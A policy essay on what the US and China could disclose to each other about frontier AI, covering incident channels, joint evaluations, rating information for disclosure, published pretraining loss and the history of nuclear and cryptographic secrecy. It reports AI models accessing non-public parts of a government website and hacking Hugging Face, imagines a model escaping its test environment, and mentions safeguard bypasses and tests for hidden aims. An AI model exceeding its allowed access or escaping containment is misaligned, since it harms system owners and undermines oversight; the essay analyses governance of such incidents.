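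A government could declare how its companies divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this breakdown, along with how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Anthropic gives its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to monitor these figures. It intends the measurements for the public, but a rival government could use them too.

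The categories would need careful definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They look for a definition that experts can apply consistently, even when companies try to disguise their work. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities research, but they would ignore activities that use very little computation.

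The simplest solution would be to count everything a company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some safety research and product development, so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on safety, but they would drop the exemptions if those proved too hard to judge. Rival states would probably have to drop them sooner than a single country would, because an American laboratory and a Chinese official might never agree on whether making a model more reliable is safety research.

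### Warning of an incident

Incident warnings have to travel much faster than other reports. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 are examples of what governments might have to report. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during internal training and testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's personal records. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

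Whether Washington should have told Beijing about the Australian case depends on the definition of an incident. If governments reported only serious harm, the case would probably not qualify. If they warned only the country whose network a model had entered, Washington would warn only Australia. A rule covering any model that acted outside its developer's control would require warning China too, because the same thing could happen there.

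Suppose the model had entered a Chinese government network. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from an American company's computers and might suspect an attack. A useful first message would give the time and the affected network, state that no person had ordered the intrusion, and describe what the company had done to stop it. Chinese officials could then isolate the network, send back their own records, and delay any retaliation while both sides investigated. A fuller report could follow within a few days.

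The deadlines that companies already follow for reporting incidents are too long for notifications between rival states. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. These deadlines may suit a regulator, but a government that thinks it is under attack may respond within hours.

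An older agreement between Washington and Moscow, made in 1971, was stricter. It required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, even if the cause was still uncertain. In 1987 they agreed to open centres for exchanging notifications, and the American one is staffed day and night.

An AI channel would need staff of this kind, and contacts at the laboratories whom they could reach at any hour. A laboratory will usually know more than its government about what a model has done. But it may fear lawsuits or embarrassment, so the rules would have to require it to report before it had finished its own investigation.

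### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the two governments discussed a protocol on non-state actors in Beijing. Lawder reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would supply its own best practices and values for the protocol and then "roll those out to the world".

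In September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same week, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements, then build ways to verify them, and finally create a global alert system. Roytburg reports that Altman also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

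On 24 September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Two days later, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November. ABC News reported that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

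In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing before release as a topic, according to EconoTimes, which also reported that Bessent expected prompt warnings through the incident channel.

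Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the agreement is unclear because he referred at one point to any military decision and at another only to major military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

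Neither account mentions the incident channel, an exchange of testing methods or a separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders' meeting clearly took place, but it remains uncertain whether the dialogue's November round did. The public statements also leave most of the channel's procedure open:

| Question | Public answer by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, with no definition |
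| How soon must a government send a warning? | Promptly, with no deadline |
| Who staffs the channel? | None |
| What must a warning contain? | None |
| What should the recipient do? | None |
| Must governments give notice of training runs? | No such duty announced |

Christopher LaRoche argued in an article that EconoTimes summarises that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who warned that distrust could hold back even limited exchanges of technical information.

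There was plenty of distrust in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. The two presidents have another chance to settle the details in mid-December, when they plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

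### Shared evaluations

Governments can share test methods, share results, or test a model together. The exchange Bessent described would cover methods. For example, officials could explain how they check whether a model is hiding its abilities, without revealing how any particular model performed.

A joint test requires more coordination. The participants choose a model, agree on the tasks and settings, and run the test separately. They then compare their scores and records and look for the causes of any differences. If they use a model whose weights are public, nobody has to reveal a secret.

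The international network of AI safety institutes has tested models in roughly this way. The network grew out of a commitment at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to share information on evaluations, and first met that November in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

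The network ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025:

| Exercise | Models | Design | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether answers stayed true to a supplied text | Small differences in setup can change the results |
| Languages, early 2025 | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Safeguards varied by language, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human ones |
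| Agents, mid-2025 | Open and closed models | Tasks involving leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Testers need to agree on settings and read the records as well as the scores |

The exercises were mainly about how to test models, and they provide little evidence about which models are dangerous. But a government deciding whether to trust a rival's results needs to know how much scores depend on the testing method. If friendly institutes can get different scores from the same model, a surprising Chinese score does not prove deception. The language exercise included Mandarin and Cantonese, although no Chinese institute took part. The United States was not among the nine participants in the agent exercise.

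The American and British institutes have also shared more sensitive evaluations. In late 2024 they tested the biological, cyber and software development capabilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They also tested Claude's safeguards, and the American testers found that publicly known methods could get around them in most cases. Such a finding helps the developer fix the model but could also help a hostile government misuse it, a risk that two close allies can take more easily than rivals can.

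Rivals can already test each other's public models without asking. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. The center found that they lagged behind the best American models and that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. China had no part in designing the tests. A joint exercise on the same models would have let Chinese researchers challenge the method without either country having to reveal an unreleased model.

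### The Paris Call

The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) brings companies as well as governments into these exchanges. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the declaration on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. It presents AI safety as a responsibility shared by governments and developers.

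The signatories of the Paris Call promise to share alerts about serious incidents, to maintain ways of shutting systems down, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A company could sign and still decide for itself when a test was appropriate. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

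The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, so it does not directly connect the two main rivals. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, but no major Western democracies, according to Roytburg.

The signatures of American companies could still matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share warnings with foreign governments even though their own government has not joined the declaration. If either company found a dangerous flaw in a model, it might want to alert France while the NSA wanted to keep the finding secret. Because the declaration is not binding, the company would probably have to obey any American legal order that forbade the warning.

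## The case for selective disclosure

Advocates of selective disclosure would decide separately whether to disclose each fact about frontier AI research, weighing how much it would reassure rivals against how much it would help them. Suppose a laboratory has promised to warn France about a security flaw, but the NSA asks it to stay silent. The laboratory may be able to satisfy both governments by telling French officials that the flaw exists and how to guard against it, while withholding the details an attacker would need to exploit it.

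Both questions matter because a disclosure can make one government more willing to show restraint and the other less willing. In the earlier example, falling behind scores −5, so each government must be more than 87.5% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. If a US disclosure raises China's confidence from 80% to 90%, China will now prefer restraint. But if the disclosure would also help China in a race, the score for America's worst outcome might fall from −5 to −9. The United States would then need to be about 92% sure of China's restraint, and might decide to race.

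### Rating the information

A disclosure can help a rival in two ways. *Topics for Track IIs*, an IAPS guide to unofficial US–China talks, calls them proliferation and unintended capabilities disclosure. Proliferation spreads knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. Unintended capabilities disclosure shows the rival what the other side's systems can already do. Leaking weights mainly risks proliferation, while sharing test results mostly discloses capabilities.

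The ratings below are rough judgements about an exchange between the United States and China.

| Information | Reassurance | Help to a rival | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Low | Very high | A rival can run the model at once, but learns little about its owner's plans |
| Algorithmic insight | Low | High | It improves every later model that the rival trains |
| Training data | Medium | High | Practice tasks reveal what a model is for, and a rival can train on them |
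| Number and location of large data centres | High | Low | Satellites already see most sites, so the rival can check the list |
| Notice of a large training run | High | Low to medium | The rival avoids a shock, but learns how fast it must move |
| Pretraining loss | Uncertain | Medium | It reveals the pace of progress, which may be alarming |
| Risk thresholds and testing standards | Medium | Low | A developer can state its limits without giving away a method |
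| Summary of test results | Medium | Medium | A weak result calms a rival and a strong one alarms it |
| Full test tasks and techniques | Low | High | A rival can use them to bring out the same abilities |
| Safety methods | Medium | Low to high | Some also make models more useful |
| First warning of an incident | High | Low | A rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack |
| Technical cause of an incident | Medium | High until a fix is ready | An attacker could use the same flaw |

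Tests and incidents each take up two rows of the table because only part of the information about them is worth disclosing. The best candidates for disclosure are incident warnings, lists of data centres and notices of training runs. So far the United States and China have agreed only on a channel for incidents.

The ratings also depend on timing and on who is ahead. The leader in algorithms loses more by sharing them than a follower does. A test result may be a valuable secret before a company releases a model, but afterwards anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

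### Attempts to sort safety research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of rivals working together on technical safety. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the state that shares. It could expose secrets from other fields, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. It could also let a hostile partner plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

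They compare four areas of research:

| Area | Main worry | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security, or a partner plants a backdoor | Develop the tools in public and pay people who find flaws |
| Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks | A state steers the standard to its own advantage | Write down only what both sides already know |
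| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computers or software to build stronger models | Share testing software rather than chips |
| Evaluations | Techniques for testing a model's limits also make it more capable | Begin with harmless subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas, but they do not rule out the others. They base this judgment on argument and historical examples, not on any record of what past AI collaborations leaked. They leave the benefits of each area to later research, so they address how much a disclosure helps a rival but not how much it reassures one.

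*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs* (Thurnherr, 2025) rates both the benefits and the risks of sharing information, but only among friendly AI safety institutes (AISIs). For anything worth sharing, an institute would ask whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or harm national security. It would share if both answers were no, decide case by case if an answer was unclear, and normally hold back if either was yes.

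By this method, testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident are "no brainers", while detailed testing methods and forecasts of future capabilities fall into a grey area. Thurnherr would keep model weights, access to unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents out of the network, though an institute might share some of them with one trusted ally. The category can also depend on timing, so pre-release test results belong in the most guarded group until the model is released and in the grey area afterwards.

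A third scheme comes from companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what its members, which include the leading American developers, think they should reveal about tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public would get the research question, the general method and the main findings. Trusted experts and government agencies would also get the detailed methods and the full account of the threat. Only those responsible for fixing a specific weakness in a model would be told about it until the developer had repaired it or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

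All three schemes rank definitions and general methods as the most suitable for sharing, and specific weaknesses and private data as the least. Their agreement counts for less because Thurnherr is also one of Bucknall's co-authors. None of them rates exchanges between rivals on both reassurance and risk.

Better evidence that Chinese researchers would join in comes from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the product of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing helped plan it, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed. The *Consensus* identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which developers gain by sharing even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Its first example is a carefully defined risk threshold, such as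 a level of hacking ability that developers agree is unacceptable.

The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and they took much of the idea of mutual interest from Bucknall and colleagues. But the cooperation has continued, and the contributors to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry.

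The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* draws on more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents to find topics that both governments might accept, and sets aside subjects that either side would consider too sensitive. This is a sensible way to start a conversation, but it may exclude the facts that worry each government most.

### Satellites, warheads and ciphers

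States have shared parts of sensitive technologies before. INTELSAT, a consortium that the United States led from 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. American and British engineers taught other countries to build and run the ground stations, and by 1979 stations were operating in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania. The United States did not share launch sites, because a state could adapt them for ballistic missiles.

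INTELSAT could draw that line easily because a ground station and a launch pad are different objects. Even so, in 1972 US Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling China a ground station, arguing that it would improve Chinese military communications. The line is harder to draw for AI because the same model can serve both a hospital and an army.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since an accident or theft in one country would endanger others. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without authority. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Later technology was harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey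 Ding's finding that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

Between 1994 and 1999, American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on guarding nuclear material. Both governments approved the topics in advance, and the American side checked visitors' backgrounds and briefed its own scientists on awkward questions. The Americans explained how to choose places for cameras and alarms and left the Chinese to install their own. The two sides also built a model storage site in Beijing.

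A congressional committee under Christopher Cox ended the programme in 1999 by alleging that China had used such contacts for espionage. Critics later discredited many of the committee's main claims, but the exchanges did not resume. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition has since derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security, though experts from the two countries met again in July 2026. An AI exchange with equally careful rules could collapse just as quickly if a politician claimed it was leaking secrets.

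Openness improved security in encryption. The US government chose its Advanced Encryption Standard through a public competition that began in 1997, and cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates. Publishing the method did no harm because a good cipher's security depends only on keeping the key secret. Some AI safety tools may also be safe to publish. A state could, for instance, publish how it protects its model weights if the protection would still work against an attacker who knew the design.

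But a partner can corrupt a shared standard. By 2006, both the US standards agency and the international standards body had adopted a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had built in a backdoor. China and the United States would each have good reason to examine the other's verification tools for backdoors.

### Hard cases

Some safety methods also make a model more capable, so governments cannot always separate safety from performance as neatly as Shoker and colleagues suggest. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings. A government could ask whether a developer that cared nothing about safety would still want the method. Such a developer would want to train on human ratings, so a government should treat that method as a capability. The same developer would have much less use for a test that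 detects whether a model is hiding its aims.

A method that fails this test may still be worth sharing. If Washington mainly fears that a Chinese laboratory will lose control of its AI, it may accept that sharing the method also makes China's models somewhat more useful. It could describe the general finding, or demonstrate the method on an old model, and withhold the details needed to make the method work on frontier models.

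Deciding whether to disclose test results is difficult when they reveal a dangerous ability. If a report shows that a model can design a virus, rivals learn that such a model is possible, and terrorists learn which model to steal. The technique that brought out the ability can be even more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a testing technique can become a way of building better models. Their example is the finding that simply telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks.

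The usual compromise is to disclose that a danger exists and how to protect against it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their discoveries in cryptography. The compromise works less well when there is no defence to recommend, because the disclosure alarms people without helping them.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a rival could also learn to treat a short report as a sign of a dangerous model. Some experts want developers to publish more detail when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model has the ability, developers may keep most of the details private. Two governments could avoid this problem by agreeing to fill in the same brief form after every test, whatever the result.

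An incident report can expose a weakness in the sender's systems. Suppose an American model escapes from its test environment through a flaw in widely used software and enters a Chinese company's network. The Americans could leave the flaw out of their first warning. But if the Chinese company uses the same software, it will remain exposed while the Americans patch theirs, and Chinese officials may later suspect that the Americans delayed on purpose. Sending the patch to the Chinese immediately would help, although skilled attackers can often find a flaw by studying its patch.

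Laboratories also need a reason to report promptly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, recommends secure channels for sharing attackers' methods, and liability protection for developers that disclose. Protection from lawsuits would remove one motive for silence, but a foreign intelligence service could still search the report for weaknesses.

### Revealing pace without method

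OpenAI published its pretraining loss on 22 November 2026, a recent test of selective disclosure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

OpenAI measured the loss on unseen code from its own codebase. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens. A loss of *L* means the model typically gave the right token a probability of *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

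Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. A more recent model, at about 0.76 (47%), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the company's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A laboratory with a loss of 0.76 would need almost three years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate and less than five months at the new one.

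A rival learned several useful things from the figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still pays off. That is useful to a Chinese company choosing between a bigger pretraining run and more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pretraining at OpenAI had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The rival did not learn which algorithms, data or amounts of computing power produced the recent improvement.

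Whether the disclosure was reassuring depends largely on why loss began to fall faster. If AI had started to automate OpenAI's research, the trend might continue or steepen, and a rival would have good reason for alarm. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce a sudden improvement followed by slower progress. The published figures do not show which explanation is correct, and explaining the cause would probably reveal much more about OpenAI's methods.

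The figures would be more likely to frighten a nervous government than to calm it. They show a sharp acceleration, and Pachocki adds that AI could help produce a rapid series of major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. His proposal for common limits is more reassuring, since a company determined to win regardless of the consequences would have little reason to suggest them. But OpenAI did not promise to stop at a limit if others refused to.

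The disclosure prompted another 12 days later, when Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and described this as "responding in kind". American companies can reciprocate more easily than rival states because they share a government and do not expect each other to attack.

### Misleading selections

Critics of selective disclosure point out that a true fact can leave a false impression. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. A rival who saw only the losses would have thought OpenAI had made no progress.

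Comparing loss figures from different companies can mislead even if each figure is accurate. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*... that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token will be 1.0 and 0.8. The difference would disappear if both companies agreed to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

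A developer could also distort the figure on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training algorithms and data.

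Supporters can reply that two governments should agree in advance on what each will disclose, so that neither can choose only the flattering facts. The agreement could require a capability score alongside every loss figure, with both measured on the same text. This makes honest misunderstandings much less likely. It protects less well against deliberate fraud, because a government that lets a rival's auditors read its algorithms to check a figure gives up the secrecy that made sharing only the figure attractive. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let auditors check the figure without reading the algorithms.

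### Harmless facts in combination

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. In 1979, a judge blocked Howard Morland's article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews.

In the comment, gw applied the same approach to OpenAI, combining the loss chart with a public remark by the company's president, Greg Brockman, and outside estimates of how long large training runs take. From these, gw inferred that two important models were five or six months apart and guessed which of them had produced a famous mathematical result. The inferences may be wrong, but one person with no inside access made them in very little time.

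A government could learn more from official declarations. Suppose the United States declares a cluster that performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, gives notice of a 60-day training run there, and later publishes the model's loss. China can multiply the cluster's speed by the length of the run to get about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If its own laboratories need 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> to reach the same loss on the same text, China can infer that American algorithms are about three times as efficient, even though the United States never described them. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, that is a lead of one year.

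Governments can reduce this danger by disclosing less precise figures. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, which limited how much each flight could reveal. An AI declaration could similarly round computing power to the nearest power of ten. The cluster in the example would be listed at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which could mean anywhere from about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The 60-day run could then have used between about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. China's own figure of 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> falls inside that range, so China could not tell which country had the better algorithms.

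The disclosing state should also keep a record of everything it has revealed and judge each new item against that record. This complicates the original idea of deciding item by item, because the tenth disclosure may do far more harm than the first. Officials would also have to consider what companies, journalists and former employees had already made public, and no government fully controls those sources.

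### Withholding too much

Officials who decide what to release have a strong reason to say no. They may lose their jobs over a damaging leak, but hardly anyone will blame them if a rival becomes slightly more suspicious because a fact stayed secret. The executive order on classification already bars officials from classifying information when they have significant doubt about the need, but complaints of excessive secrecy have continued.

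Companies also disclose selectively. The Frontier Model Forum would share information more widely only if it were highly confident that doing so would cause no harm. That standard is sensible for biological weapons, but governments could keep a great deal secret if they applied it to all AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind only half marks for its promise to share information with governments and other companies, because the promise uses noncommittal phrases such as "may" and "aim to".

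Anthropic may have changed its mind about one such fact within weeks. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who has no inside knowledge but suspects that the company redacted loss figures from METR's assessment of its research in October. If he is right, Anthropic judged the figures too sensitive to publish and then published its loss curve on 4 December, after OpenAI had released its own.

Advocates of selective disclosure would counter this caution with deadlines and incentives to disclose. Each secret could expire on a set date unless an official gave a written reason to extend it. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, suggests 12 months for unrepaired weaknesses. A separate office could have the job of arguing for release. The strongest remedy would be a list of facts that both governments always had to exchange, so that a cautious official could not withhold any of them. But the governments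 would then also have to reveal any listed fact that had become dangerous since they wrote the list.

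## Whether secrecy preserves a lead

Officials who decide which facts to withhold assume they can keep those facts from a rival long enough to matter. In nuclear weapons and encryption, leads built on secret research usually lasted two to six years, though one lasted 16. The American lead in publicly available AI models is currently about three to nine months, even though the leading US laboratories withhold most of their methods.

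### Four ways to lose a lead

A rival can catch up by stealing secrets, by hiring people who know them, by imitating products on sale, or by making the same discoveries itself.

| Route | What the rival gains | What classification can do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Weights, code or documents | A lot, because fewer people have access and leakers risk prison |
| Staff who move | Knowledge in researchers' heads, including which experiments failed | A lot, because cleared staff must stay silent after they leave |
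| Imitation of public products | Proof that something is possible, and answers to train on | Little, unless the government also restricts sales |
| Independent discovery | The idea itself | Nothing |

A secret lasts only until a rival steals it, works it out from a released product, or discovers it independently, whichever happens first. If a Chinese laboratory would steal a new training method after three months, work it out from an American product after five, or discover it unaided after ten, perfect protection against theft would gain the United States two months. To gain the full seven months, the United States would also have to keep the product off the market.

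Classification can slow a rival's independent discovery by withholding clues. The Germans, for example, had no published figure with which to correct Bothe's measurement of graphite. But classification cannot stop a competent rival from pursuing the right line of research.

### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard began trying to restrict nuclear research before any government did. In February 1939, weeks after physicists learned that uranium atoms can split, he asked the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish evidence that splitting atoms release spare neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April, and Szilard and Fermi then released their own results. Two days after the second French paper appeared, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

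Szilard had more success after the war began. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review sensitive papers before American journals printed them. The system was voluntary, but most physicists cooperated. One withheld paper, by Louis Turner, suggested how to turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that might fuel a bomb. It did not appear until 1946.

In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to see how foreign scientists had reacted to a discovery he had helped make. He found no reaction, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took their silence as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet project.

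Flerov's inference was correct, but it may have made little difference. The historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet agents in Britain had already reported on the British bomb project in the autumn of 1941. Stalin approved a small Soviet project in September 1942.

Theft did more to help the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Weeks earlier, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

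Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Spying therefore saved it roughly two years. Soviet scientists also had their own design, lighter than the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful, which they tested successfully in 1951.

The stolen information may have saved less time, because the Soviet project was short of uranium as well as knowledge. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is among those who stress this shortage. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that uranium captured in Germany had shortened the work on his first reactor by about a year. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, also distrusted the stolen information and made Soviet scientists check much of it themselves.

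The total time American secrecy gained is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how the Soviet project would have gone if the physicists had kept publishing. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, predicted in 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. If Holloway is right, perfect security at Los Alamos would have extended a four-year lead to about six.

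The United States also gave away useful information on purpose. The destruction of Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, so other governments no longer had to fear wasting money on trying to build one. Days later, the US government published an official history, the Smyth Report, which explained which methods had succeeded in producing bomb material. The Soviet government had it translated and printed in large numbers.

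### Public-key encryption

Encryption is closer to AI research in that a discovery may need only a few people and no special materials. In public-key encryption, anyone can use a published key to lock a message, but only the holder of a separate private key can open it. Two strangers can therefore communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, developed the main ideas in secret, and academics in the United States later rediscovered them.

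| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About six years |
| A practical method based on multiplying large prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | Under four years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About two years |

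The academics who developed public-key cryptography had no leaked information and didn't know that GCHQ was ahead of them. By the time GCHQ revealed its work in 1997, open research had made the technique the basis of secure commerce on the internet, while GCHQ had made little use of it.

IBM and the NSA kept one code-breaking technique secret for about 16 years. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for the US government discovered differential cryptanalysis, which breaks ciphers by studying how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. They strengthened their cipher against the technique and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it in 1990.

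One likely reason is that few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, so there were few who might find the same idea independently. Thousands of researchers and many well-funded companies are now looking for better ways to train AI, so 16 years is a poor guide to how long an AI secret would last.

The NSA tried to control the growing field of public cryptography research. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them.

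Voluntary review worked only if everyone with a copy cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and Xerox agreed. But outside reviewers already had copies, and one copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

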